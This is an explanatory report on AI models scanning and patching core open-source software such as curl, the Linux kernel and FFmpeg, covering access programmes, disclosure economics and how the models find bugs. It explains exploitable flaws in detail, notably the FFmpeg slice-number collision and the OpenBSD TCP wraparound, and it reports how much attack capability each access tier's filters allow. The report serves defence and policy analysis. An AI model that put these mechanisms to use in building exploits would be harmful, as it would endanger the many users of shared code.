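# AI Scanning and Patching of Core Open-Source Software: Does It Reduce Systemic Risk?

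## How shared open-source code reaches users, and how its flaws are handled

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy, change and build into a product. Companies use a great deal of it because it is free and few of them want to write their own video decoder or network library. So a handful of projects, some of them tiny, supply code to most of the world's phones, servers and cars. A security flaw in one of these projects can end up in every product that contains its code.

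Since 2025, AI companies have been using their strongest models to find such flaws in this shared code and help repair them before attackers find them. The effort grew sharply in April 2026, when Jim Zemlin, head of the non-profit Linux Foundation, announced a programme that uses Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview for defence. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) promised maintainers free access and predicted safer code for everyone. His foundation is a partner in the programme, so his optimism is unsurprising. Whether he is right depends largely on what happens after someone finds a flaw, and the process for handling flaws is much older than the models.

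### Three projects and the people behind them

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time, controls the hardware and keeps programs and users separate from one another. Android phones and most servers run on it. By October 2025 it had passed 40 million lines of code, according to Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, makes the final decision on what goes in. Under him, each maintainer looks after one part, such as memory management or a family of device drivers, and accepts or rejects every change to it. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in a single release. Companies that depend on Linux employ many kernel developers.

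curl is a much smaller affair. It moves data to and from network addresses, and it exists both as a command and as libcurl, a library, meaning code that other programs call. Its founder, the Swedish programmer Daniel Stenberg, still leads it after almost thirty years. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, put the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, which can only be a rough guess for a free program that anyone may copy. In May 2026 the core and security team numbered seven. Stenberg (2026), in *the state of curl*, gave the project's size as 176,000 lines and its bank balance as $133,506; curl is not even a legal entity.

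FFmpeg, maintained largely by volunteers, decodes and encodes audio and video in hundreds of formats. Much of its input comes from strangers, since anybody can post a video file. That gives it a wide attack surface, meaning that an attacker's input can reach much of its code.

### How one flaw spreads

Developers call the original project "upstream" and everyone who copies, packages or builds on its code "downstream". For example, curl's developers fixed a flaw upstream on 14 October 2026 that also affected programs downstream. The Czech technology site Root.cz reported in *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* that libcurl versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0 contained the flaw, and that a malicious server could exploit it against any program that uploaded a file to that server through libcurl.

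Servers get libcurl through Linux distributions such as Debian, which assemble the kernel and thousands of other programs into one installable system. The programming language PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, began using libcurl for transfers soon after the library appeared in 2000, according to a November 2026 entry in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. Phones get it from their makers. *The world's biggest curl installations* (Stenberg, 2018) listed iOS and the Android versions of Samsung, Xiaomi and OPPO, and many popular apps use curl too. Browsers also come with shared components. Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, carries its own copy of FFmpeg, though it compiles in only the few formats a browser needs.

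Not all of these products had the October flaw, because their makers had built in different versions of libcurl. Apple, for example, has never shipped a very recent version. A maker that updates slowly sometimes avoids a new flaw altogether, but it also keeps the old ones.

Upstream projects also cannot repair the copies. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, describes a large US power company whose scanner flagged a file named libcurl.dll in a Windows system folder. The company asked the curl project to upgrade the file, but Stenberg had to decline. Thousands of Windows applications use libcurl, many install their own copy, and only whoever built that particular file can safely replace it.

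Shared code creates systemic risk, the chance that one flaw or failure harms very many organisations at once because they use the same component. If a thousand firms each wrote their own upload code, all thousand programs would have flaws, but an attacker would need a different method for each. If the firms share a library, one exploit (a working method of using a flaw) may succeed against many of them. Przymus and colleagues compare the possible reach of an unpatched kernel vulnerability with the CrowdStrike incident of 2024, in which a security company's faulty update crashed millions of Windows machines. One upstream repair can also serve everyone who uses the code. Systemic risk therefore depends on how many machines remain open to the same attack at the same time, and fixing a hundred obscure bugs may hardly change that number.

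Patching fixes accidental flaws, but it does not address malicious code that someone deliberately adds to a project. This happened in 2024 to the compression tool xz, when a contributor who had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust added a backdoor. The backdoor reached the users who had updated most promptly.

### Memory errors and privilege escalation

All three projects are written mostly in C, a language from the early 1970s. When a C program needs memory, it requests a block and receives the block's address. The programmer must then keep track of the block's length and whether the program has already released it, because the language does not check either. Writing past the end of a block is called a buffer overflow, and using a block after releasing it is called a use-after-free.

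Curl's October flaw was a use-after-free bug. When an upload ended, the program kept a pointer to memory it had released. Data from the malicious server could land in that memory and overwrite the address of a function libcurl was about to call, making the program jump to a location the attacker chose. Doing this reliably requires knowing exactly how the victim's copy was built and how its memory is laid out, and curl's developers expected most real attempts to end in a crash.

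Newer languages such as Rust prevent most errors of this sort, but they would not prevent most of curl's flaws. By Stenberg's count in November 2026, 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that the project had confirmed that year were C mistakes. The rest had other causes, such as logic errors. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026) describes one in which curl could pick another user's password out of a file of stored logins.

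Some flaws let a stranger in over the network, while others help only someone who already has access to the machine. In a local privilege escalation, an attack of the second kind, a user with ordinary access gains full control. The best-known recent case is "Copy Fail", which a researcher at the security firm Theori found in the Linux kernel with AI-assisted analysis. The kernel keeps copies of files in memory to save time, and the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) explains that any user could write four bytes of their choice into the in-memory copy of any file they could read. An attacker could then take over the machine by altering a program that runs with administrator rights. The flaw matters less on a laptop with one owner than on a host that many customers share. A remote attacker would first need another way in, such as a stolen password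 or a second flaw.

### CVE entries and severity grades

The non-profit MITRE Corporation has maintained a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities since 1999. Each entry has a number, such as CVE-2026-31431 for Copy Fail. MITRE lets many organisations, including the curl project and, since February 2024, the Linux kernel project, issue numbers for their own products.

Curl and the Linux kernel use CVE numbers very differently. Curl issues one when its maintainers confirm a vulnerability. The kernel's CVE team, three or four senior engineers, reviews every change that enters a stable release and issues a number for anything that fixes "a weakness or an unexpected result". Przymus and colleagues collected 6,464 kernel entries from the period after the switch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's leading maintainers, has described a CVE as a mere hint that a bug fix might concern the recipient.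 Comparing two projects' security by their CVE counts is therefore almost meaningless.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, a flaw normally receives a CVE number only after its fix has reached a stable version. The fix for Copy Fail entered the upstream code on 1 April 2026, and the flaw received its number on 22 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026).

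Severity is judged separately, most often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Assessors answer set questions about whether the attack can come over the network, whether it is complicated, whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim must do something, and how much secrecy, integrity or availability is lost. A formula turns the answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, including Copy Fail's 7.8, and scores of 9.0 or more count as critical.

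Severity scores depend heavily on who assigns them. In June 2026 curl disclosed a use-after-free flaw that arises only when a program uses a rare, outdated option, then resets the connection's settings, then shuts it down. curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) rates it Low, while *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it 9.8, or critical. For the stored-password flaw, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8926* lists a score of 4.8 from Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, and 9.1 from the catalogue's own site. Red Hat judged the attack complicated and thought it required an account and some action by the victim, whereas the 9.1 score is for a simple attack that requires neither.

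Stenberg's project rates the severity of flaws on a four-level scale, from LOW to CRITICAL, instead of using CVSS. The kernel team assigns no severity because it says it cannot know whether a given kernel runs a refrigerator or a data centre. That is defensible, but it means everyone downstream must judge severity for themselves.

### The life of a flaw

CVE-2024-11053 is a good example of how flaws were usually handled before AI models had much part in the process. A curl release in March 2000 introduced a bug that could send a password meant for one website to another when the first site redirected curl there. The bug went unfixed for 9,039 days, until someone found it and reported it privately to the project. Private reporting is the first step of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder stays silent until a fix exists or a deadline passes.

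Stenberg writes that for each report he verifies the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the mistake was introduced, drafts a public advisory, and corresponds with the finder and the rest of the team. The curl project released the fixed version and the advisory together on 11 December 2024. For serious flaws, it also warns distributions in advance, under embargo, so they can prepare.

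A released fix protects users only after distributions package it and the owner of each machine installs the package. Because their stable editions avoid new versions, distributions usually copy the fix into the old version, which is called backporting. The kernel project does the same for several long-term branches at once. Przymus and colleagues found that newer branches get fixes sooner and that severity scores are almost unrelated to the wait. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* page showed that the fix for a low-severity curl flaw had reached the testing and development editions while both listed stable editions remained vulnerable.

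A flaw with no fix is called a zero-day. Once a fix is published, the flaw becomes an n-day. Attackers can then compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, while many machines still lack the fix.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates the time between the change that introduced a vulnerability and the change that fixed it, in eleven large projects written mainly in C or C++. Because nobody records when a mistake is made, the study estimates that date by averaging the dates when the lines surrounding each fix were last changed. In a test on 1,171 vulnerabilities of known origin, the estimates were often wrong by years for individual flaws, but only 117 days too long on average.

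The mean came to 1,501 days, a little over four years. For the Linux kernel it was 1,733 days and for FFmpeg 1,092. The lifetimes followed an exponential distribution,

f(x) = (1/1501) · e^(−x/1501), with x in days,

which gives a half-life of about 1,040 days. An exponential curve has no memory. Among flaws that someone eventually fixes, one that has already survived five years is about as likely to go in the coming year as one that is brand new, roughly 22 per cent in either case. So age alone is poor evidence that a given flaw is about to surface. The sample also leaves out every flaw that nobody had yet found, and the true lifetimes must be longer.

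*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) also found that vulnerabilities last for years, with average lifespans of 847 to 1,473 days across package collections for different programming languages. Those in curl, whose maintainers trace each flaw's origin by hand, last longer. Stenberg (2024), in *A twenty-five years old curl bug*, gave a median of 2,583 days over 161 vulnerabilities, and in 2026, under his online name bagder, he put the average at eight years. Curl is among the most carefully tested programs of its kind, so its flaws may last longer partly because the remaining ones are hard to see.

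AI models now read code to find possible flaws. They also help with triage, which is checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious, by writing small programs that trigger it. They draft the reports and many of the patches. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl an automated email claiming 45 vulnerabilities, with programs to reproduce them and often a proposed fix. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Attackers can use similar models on the same code. Release, packaging and installation still depend mostly on people and existing update systems.

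*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) defines the cost of an accepted fix as the total cost of generating candidates, validating them, preparing the repair and getting it through the maintainers' review and release, divided by the number of candidates that prove genuine. AI models push the cost of generating candidates towards zero, but the other costs remain, and validation becomes more expensive as weak candidates accumulate. Pesoli and colleagues expect maintainers' time to become the scarce resource, but their equations include no measured hours and so cannot confirm this. The equations also stop at the release of a fix and do not account for machines that have yet to install it, which leaves open which stage limits the gain in security.

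## Who gets access to the strongest models, and on what terms

Only some people may use the best models to look for flaws in curl or the Linux kernel, although anyone may read the source code. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their public models with filters that block most security work, and they keep the less filtered versions for customers they have vetted. Maintainers and criminals often use the same words to ask a model to find a way into a program, so each company has written its own rules on who gets access, what they may do and who pays.

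### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public, to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, for use on both their own code and open-source code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) justifies the restriction by citing the model's ability to attack software. For example, Mythos Preview had combined several flaws in the Linux kernel into a local privilege escalation.

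On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. For most of them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That comes close to choosing members by systemic risk. But each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access, which is easier for a large company than for a few volunteers.

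Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After the credits, participants pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text a few characters long) the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. At roughly ten tokens a line, reading curl's 176,000 lines once would cost about $44, and reading the kernel's 40 million lines once would cost about $10,000. A serious scan costs much more because the model reads the same code many times and writes a lot of output.

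Anthropic has given less cash than credits. It donated $4 million in cash: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August it announced a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for organisations that help maintainers, but according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), this money also comes as credits. Credits cover scanning and draft patches but not the people who check reports and review patches, and Pesoli and colleagues expect a shortage of that labour. Zemlin had argued that only free tools would reach maintainers widely. Anthropic has largely made the model free for them, but it has funded very little of the human checking and review.

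The same August announcement introduced a way to share a strong model's results without giving access to the model. A company can have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan code it owns and return a list of findings with suggested fixes. The company cannot prompt the model directly, so it cannot ask for an exploit, which is why Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access. A list of unfixed flaws is still sensitive, though, and people other than the owner also have copies of open-source code.

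### Access tiers since the autumn

On 6 October Anthropic replaced invitation-only access with an application process. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the merger of Glasswing with a smaller scheme that had loosened the filters on the company's public models for vetted customers. The merged programme has three tiers, and Glasswing's existing members moved into the highest.

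OpenAI started its own programme, Daybreak, in May and split it into two tiers in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

| Tier | Who may apply | Work allowed | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Two-day target for a reply |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Adds authorised attacks on systems and exploit development | Two-week target; at most 75 users |
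| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only | Adds authorised testing of systems such as power grids and flight control | Review together with the US government; at most 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, checking patches | General models with fewer filters |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Adds exploit validation and security testing | Specially trained security models |

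Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires organisations to give a business registration number. Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Nearly everyone must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. From 15 December, even the lowest tier requires phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants may try again after seven days.

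For a small open-source project, the important difference is between Defense Access, which lets a maintainer check whether a reported flaw is real, and Red Team Access, which allows exploit development but is closed to individuals. Curl has no registration number because it is not a legal entity, so its developers would presumably have to apply individually for Defense Access. OpenAI is less strict and admits approved individuals to Daybreak Red, although since September it has required all individual Daybreak users to use hardware security keys.

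Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, to measure how much each access tier allows. Claude Opus 5.5 had five attempts at each challenge. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user was unverified. Under Defense Access they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they interrupted none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6 per cent success rate without safeguards, practically the same as under Red Team Access. On this test, Red Team customers get the model's full attacking ability, so safety at that tier depends on how Anthropic vets and monitors them.

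OpenAI ran a similar check with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining exploits together or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with the normal filters. It completed only 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters, because OpenAI has also trained the model itself to refuse such work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3 per cent, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. The Hacker News named Cisco, Cloudflare, IBM and PwC among the companies with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

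### Patch the Planet and OSS Scanner

Both companies also run programmes in which maintainers need not operate a model at all. They differ mainly in who checks the findings.

OpenAI pays people to find and patch flaws in open-source software. It began Patch the Planet in June with Trail of Bits, a security research firm that committed its whole research organisation to the first round. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how an engagement runs. Engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want. They then search with GPT-5.5-Cyber and OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and write a patch in the project's preferred style. The maintainers decide what to accept. They also get ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for their own automation.

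The first round covered 19 projects, and more than 30 have committed to take part, including curl, Go and Python. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) explains why the company did more than send reports. In 94 per cent of the widely used projects that the Linux Foundation and Harvard studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 per cent of the code added in a year. The scheme's weakness is that it grows only as fast as OpenAI can hire good security engineers.

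Anthropic ran into that limit with its own scanning. By October it had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source code, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). OSS Scanner, which it launched on 8 October, skips this review and sends the model's reports straight to maintainers. Participating projects get free periodic scans.

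The admission rules follow those of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and user security, and considers how exposed the code is to untrusted input and how many other projects depend on it. Brand new projects and most copies of existing ones do not qualify. Maintainers can specify which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave. Unvalidated findings have no 90-day publication deadline, which eases some of the pressure on maintainers, though the 90 days may begin if Anthropic later confirms a flaw.

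Anthropic had some grounds for dropping the human check. Professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version. Only one was invalid, and 11 were real but duplicates, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Curl's maintainers had a poorer experience with their November batch, in which Anthropic had rated all but one finding as low severity. Stenberg calls the findings trivial in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and may reconsider taking part.

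Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the work of sorting findings is shifting onto the maintainers whom Glasswing promised to help. His criticism is fair, although enrolment is voluntary and Anthropic recommends the service only to teams that already keep up with verified reports. Teams that cannot keep up, which probably include some of the most exposed, must wait for Anthropic's reviewers or for a programme like OpenAI's.

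### What the partners say they found

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, CNA reported in October. The number comes from a survey that drew only 33 reports, ETV Bharat noted, and the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Scaling the total from 33 respondents to some 200 members gives roughly that result, but it assumes that the partners who did not answer found as much as those who did. Partners who found little may well have been less likely to respond.

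Most of these flaws were in the partners' own systems. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects found about 5,500 verified vulnerabilities between April and October, about 4 per cent of the combined total.

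The 5,500 figure is more relevant to the safety of shared code, because a flaw in a bank's internal payment system endangers only that bank and its customers. The 129,000 figure also matters, since partners such as Microsoft and Apple sell software that runs on a huge number of machines. But the published totals do not separate flaws in such products from flaws in private systems, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 129,000 posed systemic risk.

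### The argument for a head start

Anthropic's case for restricting access depends on timing. Mythos and models like it make it easy to find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June the company expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some could release them without safeguards. If maintainers of widely used software get a strong model first, they can fix the flaws that later models would find, leaving attackers fewer to use. OpenAI defends Daybreak in much the same way.

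The plan can work only if the fixes arrive before attackers get an equivalent tool. The fixes are slow. Of the 5,087 open-source vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed by 2 November, it knew of patches for 629. People disagree about whether attackers already have an equivalent tool.

When Mozilla searched Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, it found less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the 271 that Mythos Preview later helped it find and repair in Firefox 150. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but effort alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The security writer Bruce Schneier therefore goes too far in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) when he calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models.

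A milder form of Schneier's objection holds up better. Anthropic conceded in its May update that many public models already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though they miss the subtlest ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. OpenAI's June test results fit this. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent and the general GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, they scored 39.5 and 25.95 per cent.

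Two months later, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. Stenberg also doubts that curl needed Anthropic in particular. He expects that if his project had not asked for a scan, someone else with a capable model would have found and reported the same flaws.

The restrictions seem to limit writing exploits more than finding flaws. Anthropic's public models will still look for vulnerabilities in source code that the user owns, which is a weak barrier for open-source code because anyone can download curl and present it as their own project. Defenders with special access probably have only a small lead over attackers with public models on ordinary flaws, but their lead looks larger on difficult flaws and working exploits.

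Open-weight models threaten that lead too. Their makers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run them, and no company can vet the users, watch for misuse or withdraw the model afterwards. A determined user can also retrain a model to stop refusing requests. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months. In June, Anthropic forecast that rival models would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027, so the lead may already be running out.

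On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" ability in its unreleased model Astra. A model can reach that level by building working zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

A lead of a few months helps a company that can patch its own servers in a week. It helps the developers of a library much less, because old copies of the library remain in other companies' products for years. Anthropic promises verified customers each new Mythos model, which renews their lead every time. But a stronger model will presumably also find flaws that the previous one missed, and those will need fixing too.

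### Who decides, and the interruption in June

The other objection concerns the companies' power to decide who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic partly accepts the objection. In April it suggested that an independent body might be the best long-term home for such work, and in June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations. OpenAI has written that defensive tools should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few", and by June it had arranged access for EU institutions and for government partners in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. October's tiers partly address the objection because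 the rules are public and anyone may now apply for the lowest tier. However, the companies still judge the applications, and the US government takes part in reviews for Anthropic's highest tier.

The US government showed its power over access in June. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 that month together with Fable 5, a version for the general public that blocks most security work. Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, citing urgent security concerns. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends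 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

On 26 June the department let some "trusted" domestic organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Four days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, withdrew the controls altogether. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July.

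Defenders probably lost little work in those nineteen days. The models were so new that few teams could have depended on them yet, and the order named only those two, so older models presumably stayed in use. Attackers who used other companies' models or open-weight ones lost no access.

Using nationality as the test is more worrying for open-source software, because its maintainers live all over the world. Anthropic could not lawfully have let Stenberg, who is Swedish, use Mythos 5 to check curl. Only ten days before the order, Anthropic had announced new Glasswing members from more than 15 countries. When the ban eased, American organisations got access first.

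## How a model finds a flaw that years of testing missed

Restricting a model makes sense only if it finds flaws that older tools miss. The older tools are good, and developers have used them on FFmpeg, curl and the Linux kernel for years. Most use either fuzzing, which runs a program on odd inputs until it fails, or static analysis, which searches the source code for mistakes without running it.

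### What fuzzing and static analysis miss

A tester can fuzz FFmpeg without understanding the decoder. The tester starts with some valid video files. The fuzzer flips bits in them, cuts pieces out, splices files together and passes the results to FFmpeg, often hundreds a second. It saves every file that causes a crash.

Randomly damaged files rarely get far into a program, because most fail an early check. The well-known fuzzer AFL therefore records which branches of the code each file reaches. When a damaged file reaches a new branch, AFL keeps it and damages it further, so over days its files reach deeper into the program. Testers usually also build the program with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to memory accesses and stops the program as soon as one goes wrong. Without it, a write a few bytes past the end of a memory block might cause no visible trouble, and the fuzzer would miss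 it.

This kind of guidance favours new branches over new values, and a line of code that works for a million values can still fail for one. AFL also counts how often each branch runs, but it groups all counts of 128 or more together. If a flaw appears only after an ordinary step has repeated fifty thousand times, AFL's records don't show that a file with forty thousand repetitions is close to triggering it.

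Fuzzing has two other limits. Somebody has to write a harness, a small program that passes each input to a particular function, and code that no harness reaches goes untested. Fuzzers also mostly detect crashes, so they can miss a bug that makes curl send the wrong user's password but keep running normally.

Static analysis covers rare branches as easily as common ones. The simplest tools look for risky patterns, such as a call to a function that copies text without checking its length. Better ones trace data through the program and warn when, say, a number from an untrusted file can reach a memory access without a size check.

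Computer scientists have proved that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether an overflow can occur, so every analyser raises some false alarms or misses some flaws. One that warns about every conceivable overflow gives developers too many warnings, mostly about situations that a check elsewhere in the program already prevents, while one that warns only about clear cases misses the rest. Both apply general rules written in advance, but many flaws depend on what a particular number means in a particular program.

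### The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that years of testing missed in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format. After an initial instruction, Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw without human help.

H.264 divides each video frame into one or more slices, each a run of 16-by-16-pixel blocks. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if that block belongs to the same slice. To check this, it keeps a table with one entry for each block position in the frame, holding the number of the slice that owns that position. If the neighbour's entry matches the number of the current slice, FFmpeg uses the neighbour.

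Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with a marker that means "no slice owns this position yet". The marker is −1, which sets every bit to 1, so a 16-bit entry reads it as 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no upper limit on it.

The code therefore works only as long as no real slice has the number 65,535. Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, so the programmers had good reason to think a slice would never reach that number, but the decoder did nothing to prevent it. If somebody constructs a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one gets the same number as the marker. When FFmpeg checks for a neighbouring block where there is none, the marker matches the current slice number, so FFmpeg treats the missing block as real. It then writes a few bytes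 outside the memory it had reserved.

The marker dates from the 2003 change that added the H.264 decoder, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. The flaw is not especially dangerous, since Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. It became famous for lasting so long in one of the most heavily tested programs. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic said automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

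In those five million runs the slice numbers were presumably small, so the comparison gave the right answer every time. The line would have counted as covered from the first run. Each extra slice runs much the same branches as the one before, so AFL's coarse branch counts would barely change after the first hundred or so slices. To expose the flaw, a fuzzer would have had to produce tens of thousands of valid slices in a single frame by luck, and testers usually keep fuzzing files small because small files run faster.

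A static analyser might have warned that the code compares a 16-bit number with a 32-bit one, but C programs contain many such comparisons and nearly all are harmless. To see why this one was not, a reviewer has to work out what the table is for, notice that 65,535 has a special meaning in it, and ask whether a real slice could have that number. A good human reviewer could do that, but apparently none did in sixteen years.

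Carlini and colleagues say this flaw shows "the qualitative difference that advanced language models provide". That difference is real, but it is not unique to Mythos Preview. The blogger tosanjay notes that several teams soon rediscovered the flaw with other models. The firm Vidoc Security gave two public models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, three attempts each and rated both results partial. These tests were easier than the original search because the testers already knew there was a flaw to find.

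### Guessing from the code, then running it

Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developer who added the faulty code in 1998 later built an AI workflow and tried it on the same code. In an article published by APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the developer summarizes the method as "Hypothesize statically, validate by execution."

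Anthropic's researchers put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, and runs the program to test the guess, adding debugging code where needed. It then either reports a flaw, with an input that triggers it, or says that it found nothing.

Without guidance, many copies of the model would find the same few bugs. So the researchers first have the model grade every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file of constants gets a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. Each copy then starts from a different file, with the highest-graded files first. At the end, another copy reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting.

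The model's main advantage over fuzzing is that it can choose inputs based on its analysis of the code. Once that analysis suggests that slice number 65,535 will collide with the marker, the model can write a short program that builds a video containing that slice. It may need only a handful of test files, while a fuzzer uses millions.

The OpenBSD flaw shows how far such reasoning can go. When one computer sends data to another over TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, the receiver can report which stretches of data have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked the end of each reported stretch but not its start, and this omission was normally harmless. Elsewhere, the code would crash if a single report both removed the only gap in the list and added a new one after it. That required the reported start to be at or below one number and also above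 a larger one, which is impossible in ordinary arithmetic.

TCP numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way round. Half past six is five and a half hours after one o'clock, so it counts as later than one. It is six and a half hours after twelve but only five and a half hours before it, so it counts as earlier than twelve. Because the code never checked the start, an attacker could send a number that counted as both later than the higher limit and earlier than the lower one, and crash the machine. If the two limits were 1,500 apart, about the size of one packet, a random choice from the four billion possible numbers would hit the right range about once in three million tries. A fuzzer would also need an open connection with exactly one gap in its list.

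A larger test gives stronger evidence for the method. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It grades the worst crash from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program executes next. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest grades and reached grade 5 in ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached grade 1 between 150 and 175 times, grade 2 about 100 times and grade 3 once. Many of the low-grade crashes may not matter for security, but Mythos Preview caused crashes at about one entry point in twelve, which means that fuzzing had missed many bugs.

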